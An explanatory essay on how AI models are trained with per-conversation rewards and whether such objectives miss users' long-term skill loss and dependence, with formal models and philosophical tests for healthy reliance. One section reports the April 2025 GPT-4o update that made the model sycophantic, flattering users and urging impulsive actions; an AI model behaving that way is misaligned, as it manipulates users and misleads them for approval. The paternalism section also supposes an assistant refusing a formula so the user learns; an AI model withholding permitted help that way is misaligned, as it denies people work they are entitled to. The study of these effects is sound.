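# Single-Conversation Training Objectives and Users' Long-Run Capability and Independence

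## How assistants are scored, and what one conversation leaves out

A single-conversation training objective is a reward that a developer computes only from what happens inside one conversation between a user and an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Here, "conversation" and "session" both mean one uninterrupted exchange, which is close to how Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) define a session in *Long-term Measurements*.

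An assistant's help affects both how well a user does a task with the assistant available (assisted performance) and how well the same user does the same kind of task without it (unaided competence). A reward computed within one conversation can measure assisted performance fairly directly. Changes in unaided competence and in the user's reliance on the assistant build up over weeks, across conversations that developers score one at a time.

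### Training on preferences

A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

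Developers call that further training post-training. In the classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022, they first fine-tune the model on questions paired with good answers so that it learns the format. Next they collect preferences by showing a rater two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, often on a five-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. They usually keep only which response the rater preferred, not how strongly. People who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, so the preferred one is not necessarily correct.

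No company can ask a person about every response that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a number $r$, and the gap between two numbers fixes the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier part of the conversation. If two responses have equal scores, raters should choose each about half the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, they should choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

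In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

Developers now combine human ratings with other signals. Language models often do the rating instead of people, and in mathematics or programming a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company tries to reward: correct answers, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. OpenAI stresses that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, and this weighting became important for its own product in 2025.

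### From single replies to whole conversations

Real use runs over several turns, but each score applies to a single reply, with earlier turns as context. According to Lambert, raters normally state a preference only on the last reply in a conversation. When they rate every turn, developers commonly split the conversation into separate training prompts, each containing everything up to that point, with one reply to score.

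Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, explain what goes wrong. Suppose a user wants an engaging article. An assistant that drafts an introduction and then lists some conclusions may earn a good mark for each reply and leave the user with a text that does not hang together. A question about tone might earn less as a reply and lead to a better article. So they scored each reply by the conversation that it leads to. For a reply $m_j$ and a user with goal $g$, the reward is

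$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{later turns} \mid g)\right]$$

The conversation score $R^*$ combines a task score (for example, whether the final code passes its tests), a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and a length penalty that grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1.

The formula averages over many possible continuations of the same conversation, more than any person would sit through. Wu and colleagues therefore used a simulated user, a language model that receives a goal and the conversation so far and writes what a person with that goal might type next. Against simulated users, the resulting assistants beat the best baseline by 18.5% on task measures. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. These gains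 are a good argument for scoring whole conversations rather than single replies. But the "long-term" effects in *CollabLLM* are limited to later turns of the same conversation, and the team looked at most three turns ahead when comparing reward designs.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, scored each simulated conversation once, at its end. A conversation ended when the simulated user signalled that it was over, or after five exchanges. That limit covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real ones. Two language-model judges read the transcript and a summary of what the user wanted, and the reward was the mean of their marks from 0 to 10. In a study with 283 participants, an assistant trained against a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the assistant it started from,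 no better than chance, while one trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%.

Two papers from October 2026 also score assistants within a single conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user produces private reactions and a numerical rating at each turn, and the ratings become the assistant's reward. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the rewards come from complete simulated conversations.

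However good the simulator, this kind of score can't measure what happens after the conversation ends, because the judge has only the transcript. Suh and colleagues' simulated user has an intent and, in one variant, a temperament such as impatience. It has no skill level that good or bad help could change, and nothing carries over from one training conversation to the next.

Developers have sound reasons to score only single conversations. Preference labels from one session are easy to collect and optimise, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) grant in *Position*, although they criticise the practice. Outcomes that arrive weeks later are sparse and noisy, and a developer who observes one can hardly tell which of several hundred replies caused it. Anderson and colleagues focus on personal advice and well-being, but this credit-assignment problem applies just as much to skills at work.

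### Twenty requests for one formula

An office worker might need to add up sales for one region and one month in a spreadsheet every week. The formula needs the column to add, plus the region and month columns with a condition for each. She asks the assistant for the formula, pastes it in, and it works. The conversation takes three minutes. A judge reading the transcript sees a finished task, little text and a contented user, and scores it 9 out of 10. She comes back the next week with a different region, and keeps coming back each week. After twenty such conversations, she has spent an hour on formulas and the average score is 9.

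Now suppose a different assistant, which gives her the formula but also explains the three ingredients and asks her to try the next one herself. The conversations take eight minutes, and the judge, who deducts for length, gives 7, 7 and 8. From the fourth week she writes the formula on her own in a minute. The average score is a little over 7, and the sum is 22 against 180. Yet the worker has spent 41 minutes in all, and she can now do the job when the assistant is unavailable. The seventeen conversations that never took place add nothing to either figure. (All these numbers are invented; the deduction for length is modelled on the one in *CollabLLM*.)

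Handing over the formula may be the right response in this example. The user may not want to learn it and may be unlikely to need it without the assistant, in which case twenty quick successes are what she wanted and a lesson would waste her time. If she had asked for an explanation, a judge who knew her intent could have rewarded one within a single conversation, but could not have seen whether she retained it. That depends on the user state, meaning her skill and her reliance on the assistant at the start of each conversation, which earlier conversations have shaped. If the user state never changed, the twenty scores would miss nothing of this kind.

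### Four effects that appear only across conversations

Twenty identical transcripts could come from workers in very different situations. Suppose each worker takes a test of ten formulas, without the assistant, before the first request and after the twentieth. Suppose also that a colleague with the same initial skill writes her own formulas over the same months. The figures below are again invented.

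| Effect | Worker's unaided score, before and after | Colleague's unaided score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skill atrophy | 8, then 5 | 8, then 8 |
| Foregone learning | 3, then 3 | 3, then 7 |
| Dependence | 8, then 8 | 8, then 8 |
| Growth in competence | 3, then 9 | 3, then 7 |

Skill atrophy is the decline of a skill the user already had, through lack of practice. Detecting it requires an earlier measurement of that user's skill. Mitchell and colleagues count this kind of deskilling among what they call longitudinal effects, which emerge or grow stronger with continued use. They point to an older parallel, that people who rely on navigation tools can lose some of their ability to find their own way.

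Foregone learning is harder to notice. The user never acquires a skill she would have gained through practice, because the assistant did the work. Her own scores stay flat, so the loss shows only when she is compared with the colleague. Experimenters can set up such comparisons, and some have found that even brief help from an AI lowers people's later performance without it.

Dependence may not show up in a skill test. Reliance means using the assistant for a task, whether or not that is good for the user. It becomes dependence when she cannot easily stop or would not endorse the habit on reflection. The worker in the table can still write eight formulas out of ten, but she may put the job off whenever the service is down, or no longer trust formulas she wrote herself. Anderson and colleagues count this loss of self-efficacy, a person's belief in her own ability, among the harms that single-session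 evaluation tends to miss. To detect dependence, a researcher has to watch what happens when the user tries to do without the assistant, or ask her how she regards her use of it. Mitchell and colleagues list questionnaires for compulsive use of chatbots and for behavioural dependency on them.

A worker can also become more competent, as a good tutor intends, when the transcript shows the assistant only handing over answers, if she takes each formula apart before pasting it. Her unaided score rises, here by more than practice alone achieved. Usage records might show her making harder requests, or fewer of the old kind. But her requests would also drop if she had given up on the product in annoyance, so the records alone cannot establish that she became more competent.

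### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented a case in which short-term feedback misdirected training. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and, according to the company, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored usage over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April.

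The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable response, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote more broadly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

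The checks before release relied on similar evidence. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the positive user signals and later called that decision wrong.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user comparisons look good, add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It also changed the reward by scoring model responses for sycophancy and using the score as a training signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On OpenAI's own test, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5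 model. In early live traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports.

This repair gives some support to defenders of single-conversation objectives. OpenAI had blamed flattery on short-term feedback, but reduced it by adding another short-term score, one that grades individual responses. That was possible because a grader who looks for flattery can see it in the response. But a grader can't tell from a correct spreadsheet formula what it means that the user has asked for it twenty times.

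In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That measure counts the worker who asked for the same formula twenty times as a weekly user, but not the one who learned it in three weeks, unless she returned with other questions.

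## Deciding which skills matter: healthy reliance and harmful dependence

Most adults learned long division at school and now use a calculator, and few mind. An office worker who asks for the same spreadsheet formula twenty times may have given up just as little. Before developers can account for lost skills in a training objective, they have to decide which losses are bad for the user. The definition of dependence above (reliance that a person cannot easily stop, or would not endorse on reflection) is a start, but developers also need tests for a particular skill and person.

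A drop in performance when a tool is removed does not by itself show that reliance on the tool is harmful. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the immediate difference between a person's results with and without a tool the tool-removal cost. He points out that this measures what the tool contributes at that moment, and is not evidence that the person's skill has declined or that she depends on the tool psychologically. For example, even a carpenter who is good with a handsaw works more slowly without her power saw.

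### Why relying on tools and experts is normal

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended relying on tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They added that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, a withdrawal test, which measures what a user can do once the assistant is gone, would be a strange way to measure what Otto can do.

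Clark and Chalmers did not think that every tool qualifies as part of a person's mind. Otto, their example, always has his notebook with him, finds entries easily and trusts them automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this condition is essential. An AI assistant on a phone is just as easy to reach, and some users trust it automatically, but it composes new answers that the user has never accepted. It also changes more than a notebook does. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users in July 2026 and set 23 December as the target date for retiring it from Chat, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. Newer models take over the same jobs, but what users learned about the old model's typical mistakes may no longer apply.

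Critics deny that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argued that a close causal link between a tool and a mind does not make the tool part of the mind. Robert Rupert (2004) argued that human memory has features notebooks lack, such as interference between old and new associations, and that it is enough to say that people depend heavily on their surroundings. Choosing a training objective doesn't require settling this dispute, since Otto has good reason to keep his notebook either way. Kim Sterelny's *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010) raises a more practical difficulty. People can safely trust a resource without checking it only if nobody else has both the chance and the motive to tamper with it. Otto's private notebook usually meets that condition, but an AI assistant may not, because a company trains and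 revises it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI accidentally trained an assistant to flatter users.

People depend on experts as well as on objects. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. If knowing something required having all the evidence yourself, nobody would know the paper's result. Hardwig concluded that a person can rationally believe something because they have good reason to think someone else has good evidence for it. A layperson who insisted on working everything out for herself would often end up with worse beliefs.

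Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) accepts that laypeople cannot avoid depending on experts, but denies that this dependence has to be blind. A novice can compare rival experts' arguments, see whether other experts agree, look at credentials, ask who stands to gain, and examine track records. Goldman also warned that agreement adds little when the experts are not independent of one another. So a user who asks the same model twice, or asks two models trained on much the same data, gets less than an independent second opinion. She can still learn a model's track record by checking some of its answers, but this takes some skill of her own.

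Clark and Hardwig are right that needing help is not a defect in itself. The replies to them limit this claim to help that the user has some way of judging.

### What calculators, satellite navigation and search engines did

Worries about lost skills are older than AI, and researchers have tested several of them. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis pooled 79 research reports on school calculators. Pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils improved theirs. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use appeared to harm basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found gains in both calculation and problem solving when pupils could use calculators in lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not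 hold back pupils' skills. Teachers in these studies generally kept teaching mathematics, so the results are little guide to pupils who rely on a machine for all their arithmetic.

The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring, though also weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008), in which people walked routes using a GPS device, using a paper map, or after someone had shown them the way. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the other groups, and they drew less accurate sketch maps than those who had been shown the route. This is evidence of forgone learning, since the GPS users didn't know the routes beforehand. To look for atrophy, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more in between showed a steeper decline in spatial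 memory. But 13 people are too few to carry much weight, and they chose how much to use GPS, so something else may explain the decline. A 2024 meta-analysis by Laura Miola and colleagues found correlations of around −0.2 between GPS use and both knowledge of the surroundings and sense of direction, but no reliable link between GPS use and how well people find their way.

The "Google effect" on memory comes from four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another, people took longer to name the colour of computer-related words after difficult questions, suggesting that the questions had made them think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated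 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the colour-naming result was among the eight that did not replicate. The saving result has held up better. J. N. Schooler and Benjamin Storm found it again in 2021, but only when participants had reason to believe that the computer saved files reliably. Saving can also help memory. In 2015, Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second one better.

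These studies suggest that people learn less of what a device reliably does for them, and that continued practice can prevent this. They give no reason to expect a general decline in thinking. But an AI assistant can take over far more kinds of work than a calculator, including the planning and checking that pupils with calculators still did themselves, so the comparison may understate the risk.

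### Six tests for a particular skill

The most practical test is whether the user will need the skill when the assistant is absent. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS had made it look obsolete, and brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable GPS. The case for keeping a skill as a backup is rarely this clear. The user may also lose only some resources, and Trattner notes that losing the AI but keeping ordinary web search is a different test from having no resources at all.

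How costly the skill is to regain matters too, because a user who can relearn it in time loses little by letting it lapse. Suppose she needs the skill $n$ times a year when the assistant is unavailable. Each time, she can either bear a loss $L$ or relearn the skill at a cost $R$. If keeping it fresh costs $M$ a year, and she attaches a value $V$ to having it for its own sake, practice is worthwhile when

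$$n \cdot \min(L, R) + V > M$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service fails twice a year, that without the skill she would lose four hours to each failure, that she could relearn the formula from a manual in half an hour, and that staying in practice takes two hours a year. With $V$ at zero, practice saves one hour a year and takes two, so she should let the skill go. If, like an airline pilot, she has no time to relearn it when a failure comes, practice saves eight hours.

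Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) reviewed research on skill loss and found an average decline of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, with larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so atrophy is easier to repair than foregone learning, where the user never acquired the skill.

A skill also matters if the user needs it to check the assistant's work. A wrong answer is harder to handle than an absent assistant, because the user may not notice it. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over in an emergency, with less practice than before. When Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in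 a simulator, the pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. Researchers have raised a similar concern about doctors who use AI to find growths during colonoscopies.

Checking work sometimes takes much less skill than doing it. The office worker can add up three rows by hand and compare the result with the formula's. She cannot check a contract clause that way, because an error may surface only in a dispute years later. The harder it is to tell from the result whether the work is right, the more of the original skill the checker needs.

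A skill may also matter because other skills depend on it. Robert Siegler and colleagues (2012) found in British and American data that ten-year-olds' knowledge of fractions and division predicted their algebra at sixteen, even after controlling for intelligence and family background. The data are correlational, but they fit the fourth-grade exception in the calculator research, where the harm appeared while pupils were still consolidating arithmetic. This test is easy to abuse, since teachers can defend almost any traditional exercise as a foundation, even one that students could drop without harm, as engineers did with the slide rule.

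Some people value a skill for its own sake. John Danaher, in *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), distinguished the instrumental value of thinking for oneself from its intrinsic value. If a skill matters only for what it produces, an assistant that produces the same thing may free the person to do something better. That argument does not apply when doing the task is the point, as it is for someone who writes poems. Shannon Vallor (2015) raised a similar worry about moral skills such as attention to others and sound judgement, which people acquire by repeated practice, although she thought technology could also strengthen them. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), considered the loss of most skills tolerable but used the term "constitutive de-skilling" for the erosion of judgement, imagination and empathy. He argued that people use these capacities constantly, not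 only when a machine fails.

An obvious objection is that philosophers tend to value their own skills highly. Nobody has a neutral list of the capacities that make a life go well, and a person who lets an assistant write her letters may give that attention to her garden or her children. Vallor and Appiah are more persuasive about judgement in general than about any single task an assistant takes over.

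The last test is whether the user, on reflection, would endorse her reliance. It resembles Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of addiction, in which the unwilling addict takes the drug while wanting not to want it. The test allows for differences between people, but reflection can be mistaken. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years may have lowered her ambitions to match, and a person who never learned to program cannot easily judge what she missed. Mitchell and colleagues also point to research on users who overestimate how much a model helps them and misjudge how much they depend on it. Endorsement is therefore better evidence of healthy reliance when the user knows what she is giving up.

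The tests can give conflicting results. Outsiders can apply most of them using facts about the work, such as how often the service fails or what later courses require, but only the user can say what she values.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which guides Anthropic's training of its assistant, Claude, treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in her interest. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Its research on disempowerment treats reliance as a matter of degree, and distinguishes a person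 who asks for direction on minor decisions from one who delegates all of them.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. One of its five values is now human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". A year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the aim to "maximize users’ autonomy" and their ability to customise the tool. The new wording comes closer to unaided competence, because a user can be completely free to choose and still lose the ability to act without help. It still sets no standard for which abilities matter. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the five values were already present in the earlier text.

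These are statements of intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is exploring new training methods to help them learn it.

### Who decides, and the charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. An assistant is clearly paternalistic if it refuses to give a user a formula because the user ought to learn. The objection is more serious when applied to training, because a developer who rewards a model for building users' unaided competence steers millions of people towards the company's idea of a good life without most of them ever knowing.

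OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models should follow instructions rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec applies similar reasoning to individuals. In passages that thezvi reproduces and criticises in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's later view as "a decision the user has already made".

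Economists have had much the same argument. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein (2003) defended gentle steering because some default is unavoidable, as when a cafeteria has to put the food in some order. An assistant likewise has to respond somehow to a bare request for code, and a single-conversation objective that rewards quick completion also steers users. But the need for some default does not make the developer's preferred one right. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) objected to the idea that planners can find a person's true preferences beneath her mistaken ones. The same objection applies to a developer who claims to know what users would endorse on reflection.

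The objection is much weaker when the user has set the goal herself. If a learner tells the assistant not to give her solutions, holding her to that respects her choice, up to a point. Under the new Spec, as thezvi describes it, a user's later instruction overrides her earlier one if she makes clear that she means it to. He would let users set rules for themselves that take real effort to undo. Some products already let users choose a tutoring role. Giving users information is also easy to defend. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism towards adults in *On Liberty* (1859), thought it right to warn someone about to cross an unsafe bridge.

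Schools, employers and the public can also have a say in which skills matter. Schools require practice that pupils would not choose, and Mill exempted children from his principle of liberty. Employers decide how much time staff have to learn. Avigail Ferdman, in *AI Deskilling Is a Structural Problem*, argues that individuals cannot protect their capacities by personal choice alone if their surroundings give them no occasion to use those capacities. AI companies can also consult the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec in response to some disagreements. A survey can help set a default, but it cannot show whether a particular student wants to learn.

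There is a strong objection that it is paternalistic to reward unaided competence for all users, whatever they want. The objection is weak when the user has asked to learn, and it does not apply when the user's lack of skill endangers other people.

### Four people who ask for the same code

Suppose four people each ask an assistant for a function that converts a sensor's readings into temperatures and rejects impossible values. One is a professional programmer with a deadline that afternoon. Another is a student with a course assignment, and a third is a hobbyist building a thermostat for his greenhouse. The fourth reviews the software in incubators for newborns and wants a reference version to compare with the manufacturer's code.

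| Test | Professional | Student | Hobbyist | Safety reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would endorse the reliance on reflection | Yes, for routine code | Not if she took the course to learn | Yes, if he mainly wants a working thermostat | Only while she can still judge the result |
| Needs the skill when the assistant is absent or wrong | Sometimes, as in an urgent repair | Yes, in examinations and later work | Rarely | Yes |
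| Needs it to check the work | Yes | Yes, and cannot do so yet | Little; a thermometer will do | Yes; checking is her job |
| Builds other skills on it | Few new ones | Many | Few | Yes, recognising unfamiliar faults |
| Cost of regaining it | Low | High, since she never had it | Low stakes | High, and errors may come first |
| Values it for its own sake | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Possibly his main reason | Depends on the person |

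The professional should get the code at once, with a note of any assumption she needs to check. She already has the skill, and skipping one exercise will not remove it. If she wrote no code herself for two years, the answers in her column could change, although each request would look as reasonable as this one.

For the student, the finished function may be worse than no help, because she would hand in a correct assignment without getting the practice that later courses depend on. But the assistant may not know that she is a student, and if she has already mastered the topic and is short of time, her situation resembles the professional's. The assistant can ask in one sentence what she wants from the exercise instead of guessing.

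Whether the assistant should write the hobbyist's code depends on what he wants from the project, which only he can say. If he just wants healthy tomatoes, the assistant should give him the code, and he doesn't need to learn how it works. If he enjoys programming, the assistant could spoil his hobby by finishing the code for him, even though he needs the skill for nothing else.

The reviewer can compare her work with the assistant's version, but she should work out the impossible values herself first. If she and the manufacturer's programmers both accept the same model's answer, they may share its mistake, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. Her preferences carry less weight than those of the other three people because the babies bear the risk. Her employer or a regulator may reasonably require her to keep in practice without the assistant, even if she would rather not.

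## When a one-conversation reward can represent long-run effects

Once a developer has decided that a skill matters to a user, a reward for one conversation can account for that skill by including a value for the user's state at the end of the conversation. Without that term, the reward is guaranteed to give the right result only under fairly narrow conditions, which can be stated exactly with a little notation.

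### Adding up the conversations

Let $s$ be the user state at the start of a conversation, here taken to include anything from the past that affects what happens later. Let $a$ be the way the assistant behaves, for example handing over a formula or explaining it first. The conversation earns a reward $r(s,a)$, the score that ordinary training uses. The user then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. This transition covers what she learned in the conversation and what she forgets or practises before she comes back. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, fixes how much the next conversation counts compared with this one. The long-run return is

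$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right]$$

Training on $r$ alone selects the behaviour that scores best in the present conversation. This maximises $J$ if the assistant's behaviour does not change the next state, because later rewards then do not depend on what it does now. For example, someone who looks up a train time is no more or less skilled afterwards. It also maximises $J$ if $\gamma$ is zero, as for a traveller who needs one translation and will never need another.

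Outside these cases, training on $r$ alone can still produce the right behaviour, but nothing in the training ensures it. The behaviour that scores best now may also be best for the user later, as when she asks for an explanation and gets a good one. Or her state may change in a way that no later reward depends on, as when an adult forgets long division.

The sum also has to include tasks the user completes without the assistant. In the spreadsheet example, adding up conversations gave 22 points for the worker who learned the formula and 180 for the one who kept asking. Adding up tasks instead also counts the seventeen formulas the first worker wrote alone. Each earns 10 points because she now needs one minute rather than three, so the totals become 192 and 180.

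### A value for the user's state at the end

Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s how to turn a long-run problem of this kind into a series of one-step problems. Let $V(s)$ be the highest return that anyone could achieve starting from state $s$. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \left( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right] \right)$$

The expression in the large brackets scores a single conversation by adding the ordinary reward to the discounted value of the state in which the user ends up. If the assistant behaves as well as possible from the next conversation onwards, this score equals the whole return, so maximising the score now maximises the return. The same argument applies to every later conversation, so an assistant that maximises this score in each conversation maximises $J$.

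The developer has to follow users over the long run to estimate $V$, but can then score each new conversation as soon as it ends. Scoring it then requires some way to tell what state the user is in, such as a short exercise she does alone in the last minute.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves the best long-run behaviour unchanged. If $\Phi$ is $V$ itself, the best long-run behaviour is also the best for each single step. In practice this means rewarding the assistant for the change in the user's prospects. Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't affect which behaviour is best, since the assistant cannot alter the state in which the user arrives, but it stops an assistant from scoring well just because its users were already skilled.

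So a defender of single-conversation objectives can accept that some effects last for years. The practical difficulty is estimating $V$. Data from current users reflect how each state turns out with today's assistant, which may not be the best one. But an assistant trained on accurate estimates of this kind does at least as well in the long run as today's, and the developer can then repeat the process.

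Inaccurate estimates are a more serious problem. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee (1994) showed that if an estimate of $V$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, acting on it lowers the return by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01 points, the worst-case loss is almost 2 points, equal to about two perfect conversations scored from 0 to 1. A short-run measure used in place of skill must also meet its own statistical conditions. Training directly on the return across conversations would avoid the need for an estimate, but it would give the assistant an incentive to influence the user herself.

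### A break-even case

Suppose a developer has to choose between two assistants for a user. Assistant A scores 0.90 in a conversation and lowers her unaided skill by 0.01. Assistant B scores 0.80 and raises it by 0.01. If one unit of skill is worth $\lambda$ points, B is better when

$$0.80 + 0.01\lambda > 0.90 - 0.01\lambda$$

which means that $\lambda$ has to be more than 5. (All these numbers are invented.)

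Suppose skill is the score, from 0 to 1, that the user would get on a task without help. One unit of skill is then worth one point on every task she does alone, so $\lambda$ is the number of tasks she will do alone. If she has 100 tasks ahead and does 10% of them alone, $\lambda$ is 10 and the developer should choose B. If she has only 30 tasks ahead and does the same share alone, $\lambda$ is 3 and A is better. Each assistant has the same effect on her skill in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of skill would not be enough to choose between them.

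This calculation assumes that a gain in skill lasts and that later tasks count as much as early ones. Discounting by 1% per task reduces the value of a unit from 10 to about 6.3, so B is still better, but discounting by 2% reduces it to just over 4, so A is better. Forgetting has the same effect as discounting. If a gain shrinks by 5% with each task, a unit of skill is worth only 1.9 points, and the lesson isn't worthwhile even with 100 tasks ahead.

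Which assistant is better can also change over time. While more than 50 tasks remain, a unit of skill is worth more than 5 points and B is better. After that, too few tasks remain for the user to benefit enough from lessons, and A is better. If the user had the same assistant throughout, A and B would do almost equally well over the whole period, because B's early advantage roughly cancels its later disadvantage. An assistant that teaches at first and gives answers later would beat both.

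### How reliance and skill can reinforce each other

The break-even case treats the share of unaided tasks as fixed. In practice, someone who loses skill has more reason to ask for help, and then gets less practice. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) describe this loop with two equations in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*.

They consider a learner who faces many comparable tasks in each short period. Her skill is $\theta$, between 0 and 1, and she hands a share $p$ of the tasks to an AI system whose skill is $\theta_a$. The loss on a task, meaning how far the result falls short, is the square of the missing skill. A learner with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 on a task she does herself, and an AI with a skill of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Her skill changes at the rate

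$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\right]$$

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which comes only from tasks she does herself and is faster when she has more left to learn. The second is forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks she delegates. The number $\Delta$ sets its strength. The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1. Delegation changes at the rate

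$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

So she delegates more while the AI outperforms her and less once she outperforms it, and $\kappa$ sets how fast she adjusts. She bases her reliance on results on current tasks and ignores how delegation affects her skill, so she is in effect applying a single-conversation objective to herself.

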